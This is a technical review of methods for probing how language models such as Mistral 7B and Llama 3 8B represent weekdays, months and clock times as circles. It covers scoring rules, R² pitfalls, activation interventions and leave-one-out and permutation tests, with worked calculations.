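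Angular error treats a confident mistake and a hesitant one alike. A likelihood score takes confidence into account by asking how probable the true angle was under the prediction. The usual choice is the von Mises distribution, the circular counterpart of the bell curve:

p(θ) = exp(κ cos(θ − μ)) / (2π I₀(κ))

Here μ is the predicted angle and κ is the concentration. A κ of zero spreads the probability evenly around the circle, and larger values concentrate it around μ. The Bessel function I₀(κ) makes the total probability 1.

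The score is the logarithm of p at the true angle. An exactly correct prediction makes the true angle 7.8 times as likely as a uniform guess would when κ is 10, and 2.1 times as likely when κ is 1. But a larger κ also increases the penalty for mistakes. An error of δ lowers the score by κ(1 − cos δ), so being three days off lowers it by 19 when κ is 10 and by 1.9 when κ is 1. If all of a probe's predictions share one κ, the best value is about 9.6 for the probe that predicts Monday for Sunday and 2.2 for the one that predicts Thursday.

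Prokudin, Gehler and Nowozin (2018), in *Deep Directional Statistics*, used this likelihood to train networks that estimate which way a person or object in an image is facing. The networks can output κ as well as the angle, so a blurred image can get a broader distribution. The paper also shows that if κ is fixed, maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising the cosine loss, 1 − cos δ. *H-Packer* (2023), which predicts angles in protein side chains, connects this loss to ordinary regression. For predictions of length 1, it equals the squared error averaged over the sine and the cosine.

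A sine-cosine probe fitted by least squares can predict vectors of any length, not only length 1, so its fit is not exactly a von Mises fit. The networks that Prokudin and colleagues build on divide the two outputs by their length before computing the loss. A probe trained that way is not a linear regression with a direct solution. The length of its raw output is also arbitrary, since doubling both outputs leaves the loss unchanged.

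Bruns and colleagues found that the cosine loss reduced the errors of their single-output networks to 67° and 34°, but their two-output networks still did better. They suggest that the final step of the single-output networks, which wraps the angle at 360°, creates a jump that interferes with training.

A single von Mises distribution has only one peak, so it cannot represent "Monday or Thursday, but nothing in between". Prokudin and colleagues handle such cases with a weighted mixture of several von Mises distributions. A least-squares probe has a similar limitation because it learns to predict the average target. If the same activation occurs with Monday half the time and Thursday the other half, the best prediction has an angle of 77°, midway between Tuesday and Wednesday, and a radius of only 0.22.

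*ANGLE* (Pathak, Roy and Chakraborty, 2026) scores the whole predicted distribution. In its simplest form, the score is the average distance from random draws from that distribution to the true angle, minus half the average distance between two draws. Lower is better. If the true day is Monday, an even split between Monday and Thursday scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75 days, while a single prediction midway between them scores 1.5. The score suits a probe that assigns a probability to each day. For a probe that outputs only one angle, the second term is zero and the score reduces to angular error.

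### How R² combines angle and radius

The R² of a sine-cosine probe depends on the predicted radius as well as the angle. Suppose every prediction has radius r and is off by the same angle δ. The squared distance between the predicted point and the true point on the unit circle is

1 + r² − 2r cos δ

For balanced labels, the targets are centred on zero and their variance, added over the two coordinates, is 1. Subtracting the mean squared distance from 1 gives

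R² = 2r cos δ − r²

If the radius and the angular error vary between examples, R² is the average of this expression over the examples. Halving the radius gives an R² of 0.75 even with no angular error. At unit radius, an angular error of half a weekday (25.7°) gives 0.80.

Very different probes can have the same R². A probe that predicts the right angles with a radius of 0.5 scores 0.75 and identifies every day correctly. A probe that predicts a radius of 1 with a constant offset of 29° also scores 0.75, but rounding to the nearest day always gives the wrong answer because 29° is more than half the angle between adjacent days.

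If predictions lie on the unit circle but are unrelated to the true day, R² is −1, because the cosine of the angular error averages zero. Always predicting the centre of the circle gives an R² of 0, so squared error favours a small radius when the angle is uncertain. If every prediction is off by the same angle δ, R² is highest when the predicted radius r equals cos δ, and its value there is cos² δ. At an offset of 60°, a radius of 1 gives an R² of 0 and a radius of 0.5 gives 0.25.

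Hydrologists have met the same effect in models of river flow. Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, split a score with the same formula as R² into

2αr − α² − β²

where α is the spread of the predictions relative to the observations, r is their correlation and β is a normalised bias. For a sine-cosine probe, α corresponds to the radius, the correlation r to cos δ, and β is zero if the predictions are centred correctly. The score is highest when α equals r, so a model calibrated on it tends to vary too little, underestimating high flows and overestimating low ones.

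Unbalanced labels change the relation between R² and angular error because the targets vary less around their mean. Their total variance is 1 − R̄², where R̄ is the mean resultant length of the labels. The mean squared error is divided by this variance when computing R², so the same error lowers R² more when the variance is smaller. For the hours from 9:00 to 17:00, the variance is 0.38, and a constant offset of 25.7° at unit radius gives an R² of 0.48, pooled over the two outputs, instead of the 0.80 it gives for balanced labels. Comparing R² between a balanced data set and an unbalanced one can therefore mislead even if the angular errors are identical.

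### Ridge penalties and small radii

Noise alone reduces the radius. On the unit circle with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each coordinate, least squares multiplies both coordinates by 0.85. A ridge penalty reduces it further because large outputs require large weights. For N balanced examples on a noiseless circle of radius a in activation space, the predicted radius is

r = Na² / (Na² + 2λ)

With 140 examples on a circle of radius 1, a penalty of λ = 70 halves the predicted radius. R² falls to 0.75, but every angle is still exactly right.

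The effect also depends on the size of the circle. With 140 examples and λ = 7, R² is 0.99 for a circle of radius 1 and 0.49 for one of radius 0.2, again with no angular error. If the weekday circle is larger in one layer than in another, R² could be higher there even when the day is no easier to read.

Ridge can also distort the angles if the ring is not round. Suppose the ring is half as wide in the sine direction as in the cosine direction. With 140 examples and λ = 70, ridge multiplies the cosine output by 0.5 but the sine output by 0.2. The prediction for Tuesday moves from 51° to 27°, almost halfway to Monday.

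When the radius is very small, the angle is unreliable because a slight change in either output can change it greatly. If both outputs are 0.02, the angle is 45° and the nearest day is Tuesday. Lowering the cosine by 0.04 moves the angle to 135°, which is nearest to Thursday. At a radius of 1, the same change would move the angle by about 2°. At exactly (0, 0) the angle is undefined, but atan2 returns zero in most programming languages, so the prediction would count as Monday. Pathak and colleagues add a small numerical correction to avoid that point.

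Whether a radius is too small to give a reliable angle depends on the noise in the outputs. When ridge regression shrinks both outputs by the same factor, it also shrinks their noise, so the angles are no less reliable. A radius of 0.3 can be large enough if repeated predictions for the same day vary by 0.02, but close to useless if they vary by 0.3.

Reporting the angular error together with the distribution of predicted radii shows whether a low R² comes from wrong angles or from shrinkage, and which angles to treat with caution. *Spokes, Not a Ring* describes each activation in its weekday experiments by an angle and a normalised radius. A small radius may also mean that the model is uncertain between days, but a ridge penalty or noise can shrink the radius even when the model is not uncertain.

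## The circular probe for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B

The standard published example of a sine-cosine probe for calendar words is the "circular probe" that Engels and colleagues (ICLR 2025) fitted to Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They judged the probe by using it to overwrite the weekday or month inside the model and checking whether the model's answer to a calendar question changed to match. They did not judge it by R² or angular error.

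### The calendar questions

A typical weekday prompt is "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", and the model has to supply the next word. The 49 weekday prompts combine seven starting days with durations of one to seven days. The 144 month prompts, such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is", combine twelve starting months with durations of one to twelve months. The model's answer is the day or month it scores highest.

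| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 (63%) | 125 of 144 (87%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 (59%) | 143 of 144 (99%) |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 (16%) | 10 of 144 (7%) |
| Random guessing | 7 of 49 (14%) | 12 of 144 (8%) |

GPT-2 does about as well as guessing on calendar arithmetic, although its activations for weekdays and months form clear circles. A model can therefore have such a circle without being able to do the arithmetic, which is unsurprising if word statistics alone can produce one. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B can do the calendar questions but fail on the same sums written as plain modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7) ≡".

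Engels and colleagues also list every mistake by the two larger models. Of Mistral's wrong answers, 13 of 18 for weekdays are one day early, and 17 of 19 for months are one month early. Mistral gets "seven days from" wrong for every starting day. Llama's 20 wrong weekday answers are all Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, however far those days are from the right one. The mean angular error over the 49 weekday prompts, calculated from these lists, is 0.51 days for Mistral and 0.78 for Llama, even though Mistral has only two more correct answers.

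### Fitting the probe on five components

For each prompt, Engels and colleagues took the activation at the token for the starting day or month. In Mistral, this activation is a vector of 4,096 numbers. They fitted a separate probe at each layer, in two steps.

First, they found the five principal components of the activations across all the prompts. If the rows of a matrix W are those five directions, Wx reduces an activation x to five numbers. Then they used least squares to find the 2 × 5 matrix P that minimises

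Σ ‖P W x − (cos θ, sin θ)‖²

where θ is the angle of the starting day or month on the circle. The formula has no constant term. It does not need one if the activations are centred on their mean, because the cosines and sines of a balanced set of days also average zero.

The reduction to five components guards against overfitting by leaving the probe with five weights for each of its two outputs, instead of 4,096. A probe fitted to labels randomly assigned to the 49 weekday prompts would explain only about 10% of the labels' variance (5/48).

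The protection is weaker if all seven prompts for a day share the same label but the days are in the wrong order, because the baseline is then the 83% given earlier for shuffled day averages. Engels and colleagues also found circles in plots of the first two principal components at many, but not all, layers of both models, which is better evidence for calendar order.

A probe restricted to five components can also miss a circle that exists. In "Two days from Monday is", the duration comes before the day, so the activation at "Monday" can contain information about both. Engels and colleagues attribute much of the straight-line structure in their plots to the duration. If variation due to the duration filled the first five components, the probe would miss even a perfect circle of weekdays in the sixth and seventh.

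At the last token, "is", the first components of the activations show no obvious circle for the model's answer. The researchers therefore predicted each activation from the starting day and the duration, subtracted the prediction and examined what was left. This does not remove a circle of answers, because every starting day and every duration occurs equally often with each answer. At layer 25 of Mistral, the starting day and duration explained 81.9% of the variance in the activations, and a circle of answers explained another 9.3%. After the subtraction, the circle was clearly visible in the first two components.

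Feucht and colleagues repeated the five-component probe on Llama-3.1-8B, a later version of the model. They found the circle for the starting day, month or hour at its own token across layers, but before layers 22 to 25 they could not reliably find one for the answer at the last token. They take this as a sign that the model does not compute the answer by moving around the circle, and their other experiments give stronger evidence for this. The failed probe alone would be ambiguous, because a probe on the first five components could easily overlook a circle that explains little of the variance. In the month prompts for Llama 3 8B, Engels and colleagues found a circle of answers by layer 19, but it explained only about 9% of the variance, compared with 54% for the duration.

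### Writing a different day into the activation

To test whether the model uses the circle, Engels and colleagues replaced the activation at the starting day with

x* = x̄ + Wᵀ P⁺ (c′ − P W x̄)

Here x̄ is the average activation over all the prompts and c′ is the new day's point on the circle. The pseudoinverse P⁺ turns a point on the circle into the smallest set of five component values that the probe would read as that point, and Wᵀ turns those values back into a full activation. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts x̄ itself from the point. That must be a slip, because x̄ has thousands of numbers and the point has two.)

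For example, to change Monday to Thursday in "Two days from Monday is", they would write the point (−0.90, 0.43) at the "Monday" token. If the model reads the day from the circle, its answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday. The researchers replaced everything outside the circle with the average because the model might otherwise recover the original day from elsewhere in the activation.

They measured the effect by subtracting the new answer's logit from the original answer's logit. A logit is a score that the model converts into a probability for the next token. They averaged the difference over every prompt and every possible replacement (294 combinations for weekdays and 1,584 for months). A negative value means that the new answer has the higher logit. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average for weekdays was −2.58, which corresponds to the new answer being about 13 times as likely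 as the original.

In the early layers of both models, writing the new point on the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day, and usually more effect than replacing only the five principal components. The results were strongest for weekdays. In Mistral, the effect dropped off at layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day to the last token, so changing the day at its original position after those layers had little effect.

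When the researchers replaced the five components, they left the rest of the activation unchanged, so traces of the original day could still influence the answer. This could explain why two dimensions did better than the five that contain them. If anything, the comparison suggests that the model also stores the day outside the five components. It does not show that the circle carries the day better than they do.

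Engels and colleagues summarise the result on their conference poster as "Yes, the circle is causal!" The experiment shows, more specifically, that the circle is sufficient, because the model given only the circle and an average activation behaves much as it would with the real activation. Showing that the circle is necessary would require removing it while leaving everything else in place.

The comparison with the whole activation also helps rule out the possibility that the model represents the weekdays as seven unrelated directions. Suppose each weekday had an independent direction of equal length, and each answer's logit rose in proportion to the matching day's component in the activation. Writing Thursday's point into the activation would then favour the answer for Thursday even if the probe's circle had the days in alphabetical order.

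But the effect would be smaller, because seven independent days differ from one another in six dimensions and the circle covers only two of them. The new answer's average lead over the others would be a third (2/6) of its lead when the whole activation is replaced. For months it would be 2/11, or 18%. The nearly equal effects in the early layers are therefore evidence for a real circle, at least for weekdays. The evidence is not conclusive, since later layers are not linear and could amplify a weak signal.

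### Changing the radius and the angle

Engels and colleagues also wrote points that do not correspond to any weekday. At layer 5 of Mistral, they tried 100 angles, with radii from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, where 1 is the radius of the fitted circle. They recorded which day the model then scored highest for durations of two to five days. They conclude from the resulting maps that the model encodes the starting day in the angle.

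This result does not show that the model treats the angle as a continuous quantity. Later layers could simply compare the written point with seven stored directions, one per day, and choose the one with the largest dot product. They would then always choose the day nearest in angle, at any radius above zero, so the map would have seven wedges even if points between two days had no meaning. The researchers examined intermediate positions separately, with phrases such as "very late on Monday".

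### Using the probe at a different layer

Engels and colleagues had first found the weekday circle without using the arithmetic prompts. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a learned dictionary. Their autoencoder for layer 8 of Mistral had 65,536 vectors, learned from more than a billion tokens of text. They grouped vectors that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt activations using one group at a time, and plotted the principal components of the result. For one group, the weekdays formed a circle in the second and third components.

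The researchers fitted two probes at layer 8, using the same 49 prompts and targets. The ordinary circular probe took its directions from the five principal components of the prompts, while the second was restricted to the autoencoder's plane. They then used both probes, without refitting them, to write new weekdays at neighbouring layers.

| Probe fitted at layer 8 | Logit difference when used at layer 8 | Logit difference when used at layer 6 |
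|---|---|---|
| On five principal components | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| In the autoencoder's plane | −2.01 | −2.32 |

The ordinary probe was slightly better at the layer where it was fitted, but it did not work two layers earlier. The value of 0.029 is about what one would expect if the model received no usable information about the day. The average activation has erased the original day, and every pair of days occurs in both directions, so any general preference for one day over another cancels out. If the model had gone back to the original day, the difference would be clearly positive when the model knows the answer.

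A probe can fit perfectly and still write the wrong activation. Suppose one component of the activation contains the sine of the day's angle plus an effect of the duration, and a second contains only the duration effect. The probe can read the sine exactly by subtracting the second from the first. But to write a sine of 1, the pseudoinverse sets the first component to 0.5 and the second to −0.5, whereas a real change of day would have set them to 1 and 0. The probe would read both versions as the same day, but later layers might process them differently.

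The subtraction also works only where the duration appears in those two components in the same proportions. If the proportions differ at layer 6, the probe from layer 8 no longer isolates the day there. Engels and colleagues did not establish whether this happened in Mistral, but it would fit the better result for the autoencoder's plane, because that plane comes from varied text in which few weekdays follow a phrase like "two days from".

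A good fit at one layer shows that a linear readout can recover the day from those activations. It does not identify the directions in which the model stores the day, because many different readouts can do equally well on 49 similar prompts. A successful intervention at layer 8 did not identify them either, since the probe with the larger effect there was the one that failed at layer 6.

A sound probe could fail at another layer if the model stores the day in different directions at different depths, and refitting the ordinary probe at each layer did produce strong effects. But the autoencoder's plane worked at both layers, so Mistral must have kept at least part of its weekday representation in the same plane. The ordinary probe's failure is therefore some evidence of a fault in that probe. Engels and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have found a "true", or at least more robust,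 feature.

That suggestion rests on one task in one model and on an autoencoder plane from a single layer. The researchers chose the plane by eye. In a comment on Mendel's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), one of them says that they looked at about 2,000 groups from Mistral and that only those for weekdays and months seemed clearly interesting. Mendel suspects a streetlight effect: researchers already knew that small networks use circles for modular addition, so they were ready to notice circles elsewhere. An automatic score for two-dimensional structure partly supports the selection, since it placed GPT-2's groups for weekdays, months and years in the top 30 of 1,000. Still, because the researchers selected by eye, the search provides little evidence of how common such circles are.

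## Predicting a weekday or month the probe never saw

Engels and colleagues fitted their circular probes to prompts about all seven days, so the fit alone could not rule out that the model represents the days as seven unrelated directions. A stricter test is to fit the probe on only Tuesday to Sunday and check where it places Monday.

As before, the worked examples are original calculations unless a source is named.

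### What each split tests

Suppose a researcher has 140 activations, one for each day of the week in each of 20 sentence templates. Gupta and colleagues used a set of this size, with sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." The researcher could split the set into training and test data in several ways.

| Held out | What is new to the probe | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
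| Random prompts | The pairing of a day with a template | The days can be told apart in familiar sentences |
| Whole templates | The wording | The day can be decoded across wordings |
| One day | The day itself | The day's position follows from the other six |
| A run of neighbouring days | The day and at least one of its neighbours | The arrangement extends beyond nearest neighbours |
| A run across the seam, such as Saturday to Monday | The same, at the point where the numbering restarts | The week closes into a cycle |

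Holding out templates is worthwhile even though it doesn't test for order. Štefánik and colleagues trained probes for numbers on Llama 3.2 1B and found that those trained on natural text also worked on bare arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic prompts did not work on natural text.

To hold out Monday, the researcher has to remove every prompt about Monday from the training set, in all templates and spellings. The researcher also has to choose the penalty λ and compute any principal components using only the other six days. With finer labels, the size of the held-out unit matters too, since a probe for the day of the year can be tested on unseen dates while every month remains in the training set.

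An ordinary seven-way classifier cannot predict a held-out weekday, because it never learns an output for that day. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) faced the same difficulty with number embeddings in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*. Each model has only one embedding for the token "42", so testing on "42" means testing on a class absent from training. The probe needs a built-in relation between labels, such as an index or positions on a circle, to predict a label it has not seen.

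### An index has ends

Without Monday, the training labels on the index scale run from 1 to 6, so the probe has to extrapolate to reach the correct answer, 0. For Thursday it only has to interpolate between 2 and 4. A circle has no end values, so every missing day has a neighbour on each side.

The index probe predicts every missing day exactly if the days lie evenly along a straight line, but it does badly if they lie on a perfect circle. In least squares, the error on a left-out point equals its error when it is included in the fit, divided by 1 − h, where h is the point's leverage, a measure of how strongly its label affects its prediction. On a flat circle, the index probe has three adjustable numbers (two weights and a constant), and seven evenly spaced days share the leverage equally, so h = 3/7. Leaving a day out therefore multiplies its error by 7/4.

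| Day | Index | Prediction with all seven days in training | Prediction with that day left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 2.00 | 3.50 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Thursday | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Friday | 4 | 4.80 | 5.40 |
| Saturday | 5 | 5.25 | 5.43 |
| Sunday | 6 | 4.00 | 2.50 |

The squared errors in the ordinary fit add up to 9.41. Multiplying this total by 49/16 gives 28.81, slightly more than 28, the sum of the labels' squared deviations from their mean. R² therefore falls from 0.66 to −0.03.

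The prediction of 3.5 for Monday is halfway between Thursday and Friday, opposite Monday on the circle. In a cycle of any length n, the first value is also predicted to be at the opposite point, because its ordinary error is (n − 3)/2 and dividing by 1 − 3/n gives n/2, half the cycle. An index probe trained without January therefore predicts July for it, and one trained without midnight predicts noon. The two ends have less effect in a longer cycle, so the leave-one-out R² is 0.34 for months and 0.49 for hours.

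The sine-cosine probe is still exact, whichever day is missing. Three points that do not lie on a line determine a linear function on a plane, so six training days are more than enough.

### Seven clusters without an order

Now suppose the model represents the days as seven equidistant clusters, with averages at the perpendicular unit vectors e₀ to e₆. A sine-cosine probe trained on all seven days scores perfectly, as it does on the circle, but the results for the two arrangements differ when Monday (e₀) is left out of training.

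The probe's prediction for day k is w_k + b, where w_k is its pair of weights on e_k and b is its constant (also a pair, one number for each output). No training example involves e₀, so the smallest weights that fit the data leave w₀ at zero, and the prediction for Monday is simply b. To match the six training targets t₁ to t₆, the other weights have to be t_k − b. The sum of their squares is smallest when b is the average of those targets. All seven points on the circle add up to zero, so the six that remain add up to −t₀, and

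b = −t₀/6

The probe places Monday 180° from its true position, at a radius of 1/6. A ridge penalty changes the weights but not this prediction, as long as the penalty doesn't apply to the intercept.

The next table compares the two representations with a straight line. R² is measured against the mean of all seven labels, and the last column gives the average over the seven left-out days.

| Arrangement of the days | Index R², all days seen | Index R², one day left out | Sine-cosine R², all days seen | Sine-cosine R², one day left out | Mean angular error, sine-cosine, one day left out |
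|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly along a straight line | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | −0.57 | 1.59 days |
| Evenly round a circle | 0.66 | −0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 days |
| Seven clusters without order | 1.00 | −0.36 | 1.00 | −0.36 | 3.50 days |

When a weekday is left out of training, the sine-cosine probe predicts it perfectly if the days lie on a circle, but makes the largest possible angular error if they form unordered clusters. The index probe is much less helpful for telling the two apart. On unordered clusters it predicts the average of the other six labels, which gives 3.5 for Monday and 2.5 for Sunday, and it predicts the same values for those days on a perfect circle.

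In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues found that the activations for weekdays formed seven separate clusters, arranged in order around a circle. The averages for neighbouring days were between 44° and 60° apart, close to the ideal 51.4°. Clusters arranged like this should pass a leave-one-out test, so a pass is evidence about the order of the days but not about whether activations fill the space between them.

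### The training average leans the wrong way

An angular error of 180° comes from the test design and is not evidence of information with the sign reversed. Removing a label shifts the average of the remaining labels away from it, so a model that falls back on the training average always errs in that direction. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, call this distributional bias. They tested logistic regression on random data with random labels, where the chance of ranking a positive example above a negative one should be 0.5. Under leave-one-out testing, it averaged 0.23.

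When each of the seven weekdays is held out in turn, a probe that ignores the activation and predicts the training average has an R² of 1 − (7/6)², or −0.36. This is the baseline for weekdays, instead of the usual 0, and the baseline for months is −0.19. The index probe's R² of −0.03 on the circle is poor, but better than predicting the average.

The bias also affects the choice of ridge penalty. A stronger penalty pulls predictions towards the training average, so leave-one-out tests tend to favour a penalty that is too weak. Austin and colleagues correct for this by removing a second training example with the opposite label, which keeps the training average the same in every fold. A close equivalent for months is to drop July as well when January is the test month, so that the ten remaining points average to zero. An uninformed probe then predicts the centre of the circle. This doesn't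 work for weekdays because seven is prime, which means no smaller group of the seven points averages to zero.

A more dangerous mistake lets unordered clusters pass the test. Suppose a researcher subtracts the average of all seven days from the activations before splitting the data, then fits a probe without a constant. The seven centred vectors add up to zero, so Monday's vector is minus the sum of the other six. A linear probe that fits those six exactly must output minus the sum of their targets for Monday, which is Monday's correct point on the circle. The probe therefore predicts the unseen day perfectly even though the representation has no order, and it would do so even if the days were placed around the circle alphabetically. The circular probe of Engels and colleagues has no constant, so anyone using it in a leave-one-out test should add a constant and compute the centre from the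 training days alone.

### Leaving out a run of days

Real activations probably lie between a flat circle and independent clusters. Suppose the seven day averages contain a wave that goes round once a week, with strength λ₁, and faster waves that go round two and three times, with strengths λ₂ and λ₃. If a sine-cosine probe has a constant and uses the smallest weights that fit, its prediction for a left-out day lies at the correct angle or directly opposite, at a radius of

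r = 1 − 7 / (2(1 + λ₁/λ₂ + λ₁/λ₃))

where a negative r means the opposite side. If the faster waves vanish, r is 1, the flat circle. If all three are equally strong, r is −1/6, the unordered clusters. The sign changes early. When λ₂ and λ₃ are equal, every missing day gets the right angle as soon as λ₁ is more than 1.25 times as large. The weekly circle then accounts for just over 38% of the variance between days, compared with 33% in clusters with no order at all. With so little noise, correct angles can come from a weak tendency towards calendar order, and the small predicted radius is the warning.

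Holding out several neighbouring days is a harder test than holding out one. Suppose each day is represented by a unit vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.3 between neighbouring days and 0 between all other pairs. If one day is left out, the sine-cosine probe predicts its angle correctly, whichever day it is, because the missing day still resembles the days on either side. The predicted point has a radius of 0.37 instead of 1. If Saturday, Sunday and Monday are all left out, Sunday resembles none of the four training days. The probe then places Sunday on the opposite side of the week, and its predictions for Saturday and Monday are each 93° off. If the seven vectors lay on a flat circle instead, the probe would predict all three days exactly.

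Holding out a longer run of days makes the prediction more sensitive to noise. Suppose the days lie on a flat circle and the training days miss their targets by independent errors with a typical size of 0.1 in each output. The prediction error is then about 0.09 for a single missing weekday, 0.24 for the middle day of a missing three-day run and 0.54 for the two middle days of a four-day run. Months are less sensitive because a missing run of three still leaves nine in training, and the error for the middle month is about 0.09.

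If the days form a perfect circle, a probe should predict held-out days across the Sunday-Monday boundary as well as it predicts held-out midweek days. Comparing the two therefore tests whether the cycle closes. Suppose the days instead lie evenly along half a circle, from Monday to Sunday. A linear probe can stretch that arc into nearly a full circle. With Wednesday to Friday held out, it places all three within 2° of their targets. With Saturday to Monday held out, it places Sunday 31° from its target, far enough to round to a neighbouring day, and at a radius of 2.7 instead of 1. A researcher who held out only midweek days would see almost nothing wrong.

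### A probe with adjustable waves

In the version of their paper published at the ACL conference in July 2026, Štefánik and colleagues tested their language-model probe on weekdays and months it had not seen. Unlike a sine-cosine probe, it has to learn the frequencies of its waves.

The probe first turns the activation x into a list of numbers z₁, z₂, … by a linear map. It then gives each possible label r, such as 0 for Monday or 6 for Sunday, the score

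score(r) = Σⱼ zⱼ aⱼ sin(φⱼ + fⱼ r)

and chooses the label with the highest score. Every wave j has an amplitude aⱼ, a phase φⱼ and a frequency fⱼ, and training adjusts all three. A missing day still gets a score, because the waves continue through its position.

The researchers compared it with the earlier sinusoidal probe of Kadlčík and colleagues, which takes sines and cosines at preset frequencies and learns how to mix them. In a 20-fold test on the numbers 0 to 999, that probe had recovered almost all the numbers missing from training in most of the models. Its accuracy fell to zero on randomly permuted embeddings, so it needed the real order of the numbers.

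For calendar words, Štefánik and colleagues trained each probe on all the values but one and tested whether it could identify the one left out. They repeated this for every day and month.

| Probe | Weekdays identified when left out | Months identified when left out |
|---|---|---|
| Learned frequencies | 6 of 7 in every model | 11 of 12 in every model |
| Preset frequencies (earlier probe) | 3 to 7 of 7 | 5 to 10 of 12 |

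The new probe was far more consistent, although the earlier one got all seven weekdays right at its best. These are the best validation scores on the held-out values. If the same values were also used to decide when to stop training, the scores somewhat overstate how well the probes did.

Success on most unseen values is good evidence that the days are represented in order, because a probe could recover a missing Wednesday from unrelated directions only by luck. The evidence for a closed cycle is weaker, because a wave that doesn't repeat within the week could also fit days arranged along a line or an open arc. Only the days next to the point where the end of the week meets the start can test whether the cycle closes, and the day the probe missed was always one of these.

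That miss always fell on the item numbered zero, even after the researchers reversed the list, and they suspect a blind spot in their parametrisation. At r = 0 the frequency drops out of the formula and only the phase remains, so zero is at least a special position for this probe.

A learned frequency also doesn't guarantee that the last value adjoins the first. Label 7 would coincide with label 0 only if every active wave repeated exactly after seven steps, and the training labels don't require that. For example, a frequency of 45° per step describes an eight-day week, with Monday at 0°, Sunday at 270° and an empty position at 315°. The starting frequencies listed in the paper run from zero to 45° per step, just short of the correct value for weekdays, 51.4°. If the weekday probes started in that range too, training had to raise at least one frequency above 45° to find the true period.

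The missing link between the ends should make both the first and last items hard to predict, but the probe always got the last one right, so the blind spot at zero explains the one-sided pattern better. Other probes have failed at both ends. Kadlčík and colleagues used a probe with preset frequencies on Llama 3 1B, and it misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. *Successor Heads* (2023) studied model components that turn a value into the next one in its sequence. As part of that study, a linear probe was trained to read the last digit of the numbers 0 to 500 and then tried on other ordered words. It got 94 of 102 right without having seen any calendar words, but its eight errors included January, December, Friday, Saturday and Sunday. That probe assumes a period of ten, so even its correct answers reflect position in a list, not the cycle of the week or year.

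An original suggestion, not taken from these papers, is to fix the period and rotate the numbering. With a single frequency of 2π/7, all the waves in the formula combine into

score(r) = A cos(2πr/7) + B sin(2πr/7)

where A and B are weighted sums of the activation. The highest score goes to the day nearest in angle to the point (A, B). This is a sine-cosine probe trained as a classifier, and it treats Sunday and Monday as neighbours from the start. The researcher would then repeat the leave-one-out test seven times, with a different day numbered zero each time, as suggested earlier for the index probe. Renumbering only rotates the targets of a sine-cosine probe, so its misses should stay with the same days. Rotating the numbers for the learned-frequency probe would also be informative, because each day would get six chances to be identified away from the blind spot.

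### How much seven values can show

A weekday test has only seven outcomes, one for each held-out day, so one mistake changes the accuracy by 14 percentage points. Collecting more sentences makes the average for each day more precise but does not add outcomes. If the days were independent trials, 6 correct out of 7 would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 42% to nearly 100%, and 11 correct months out of 12 with a rate from 62% to nearly 100%. The trials are not independent, because any two of the weekday probes share five of their six training days. Repeating the test in several models adds less evidence than it seems to, because the models learned from similar text.

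A permutation test makes better use of so few values. For each new order of the labels, it refits the probe on the same activations and splits and records the score. The p-value is the share of orders, including the calendar order, that score at least as well as the calendar order.

The number of possible orders limits how small the p-value can be. Rotating or reflecting the labels does not change the fit of a sine-cosine probe, so the 5,040 ways of numbering seven days reduce to 360 distinct circular orders, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/360, or about 0.003. Twelve months have almost 20 million circular orders, and a random sample of 10,000 would normally be enough.

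On a noiseless flat circle, the calendar order has a leave-one-out R² of 1. Swapping two neighbouring days in the labels reduces it to 0.41, and the average over all orders is −1.04, so the calendar order is easy to distinguish from the others. On unordered clusters, all 360 orders score −0.36, so the p-value is 1.

The test can also distinguish partial structure from calendar order. Suppose a model represents the days in separate directions but adds a shared component to Saturday and Sunday. The probe would place a missing Saturday near Sunday, which might look like calendar order. However, 120 of the 360 orders put those two days next to each other, and all of them would score the same, so the p-value could not fall below one third.

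Every choice made with the real labels has to be repeated with the shuffled labels. If a researcher reports the best of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, they should also score each shuffled order at its own best layer. Otherwise, even at the smallest possible p-value, 1/360, there could be up to a 9% chance that the calendar order would fit best in at least one layer by luck. A low p-value shows only that the calendar order fits better than the alternatives. Judging whether it fits well still requires the angular error and predicted radius on the missing days.

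## Dates, clock times and numbers: testing lines, circles and other shapes

A linear probe can stretch half a circle into a nearly full ring, so a good sine-cosine fit does not rule out other shapes. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2026), Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues compared seven shapes on dates, clock times, durations and recurring events. The worked examples are original calculations unless a source is named.

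### Turning a shape into a probe

The method describes each shape by the distances between its points. Tiblias and colleagues rescale the labels to run from 0 to 1, so that 1 January is 0 and 31 December is 1. On a circle of radius 1, two labels yᵢ and yⱼ should be this far apart:

d = 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)), where δ = |yᵢ − yⱼ|

The distance is 2 sin(πδ/2) for a semicircle and δ for a straight line. The shapes differ most at the end of the year.

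| Distance from 1 January to | Line | Semicircle | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April | 0.25 | 0.77 | 1.41 |
| Early July | 0.50 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 31 December | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The other four shapes are a line and a semicircle with logarithmic spacing, a "discrete circle" that counts steps the shorter way round, and clusters, in which any two different labels are 1 apart.

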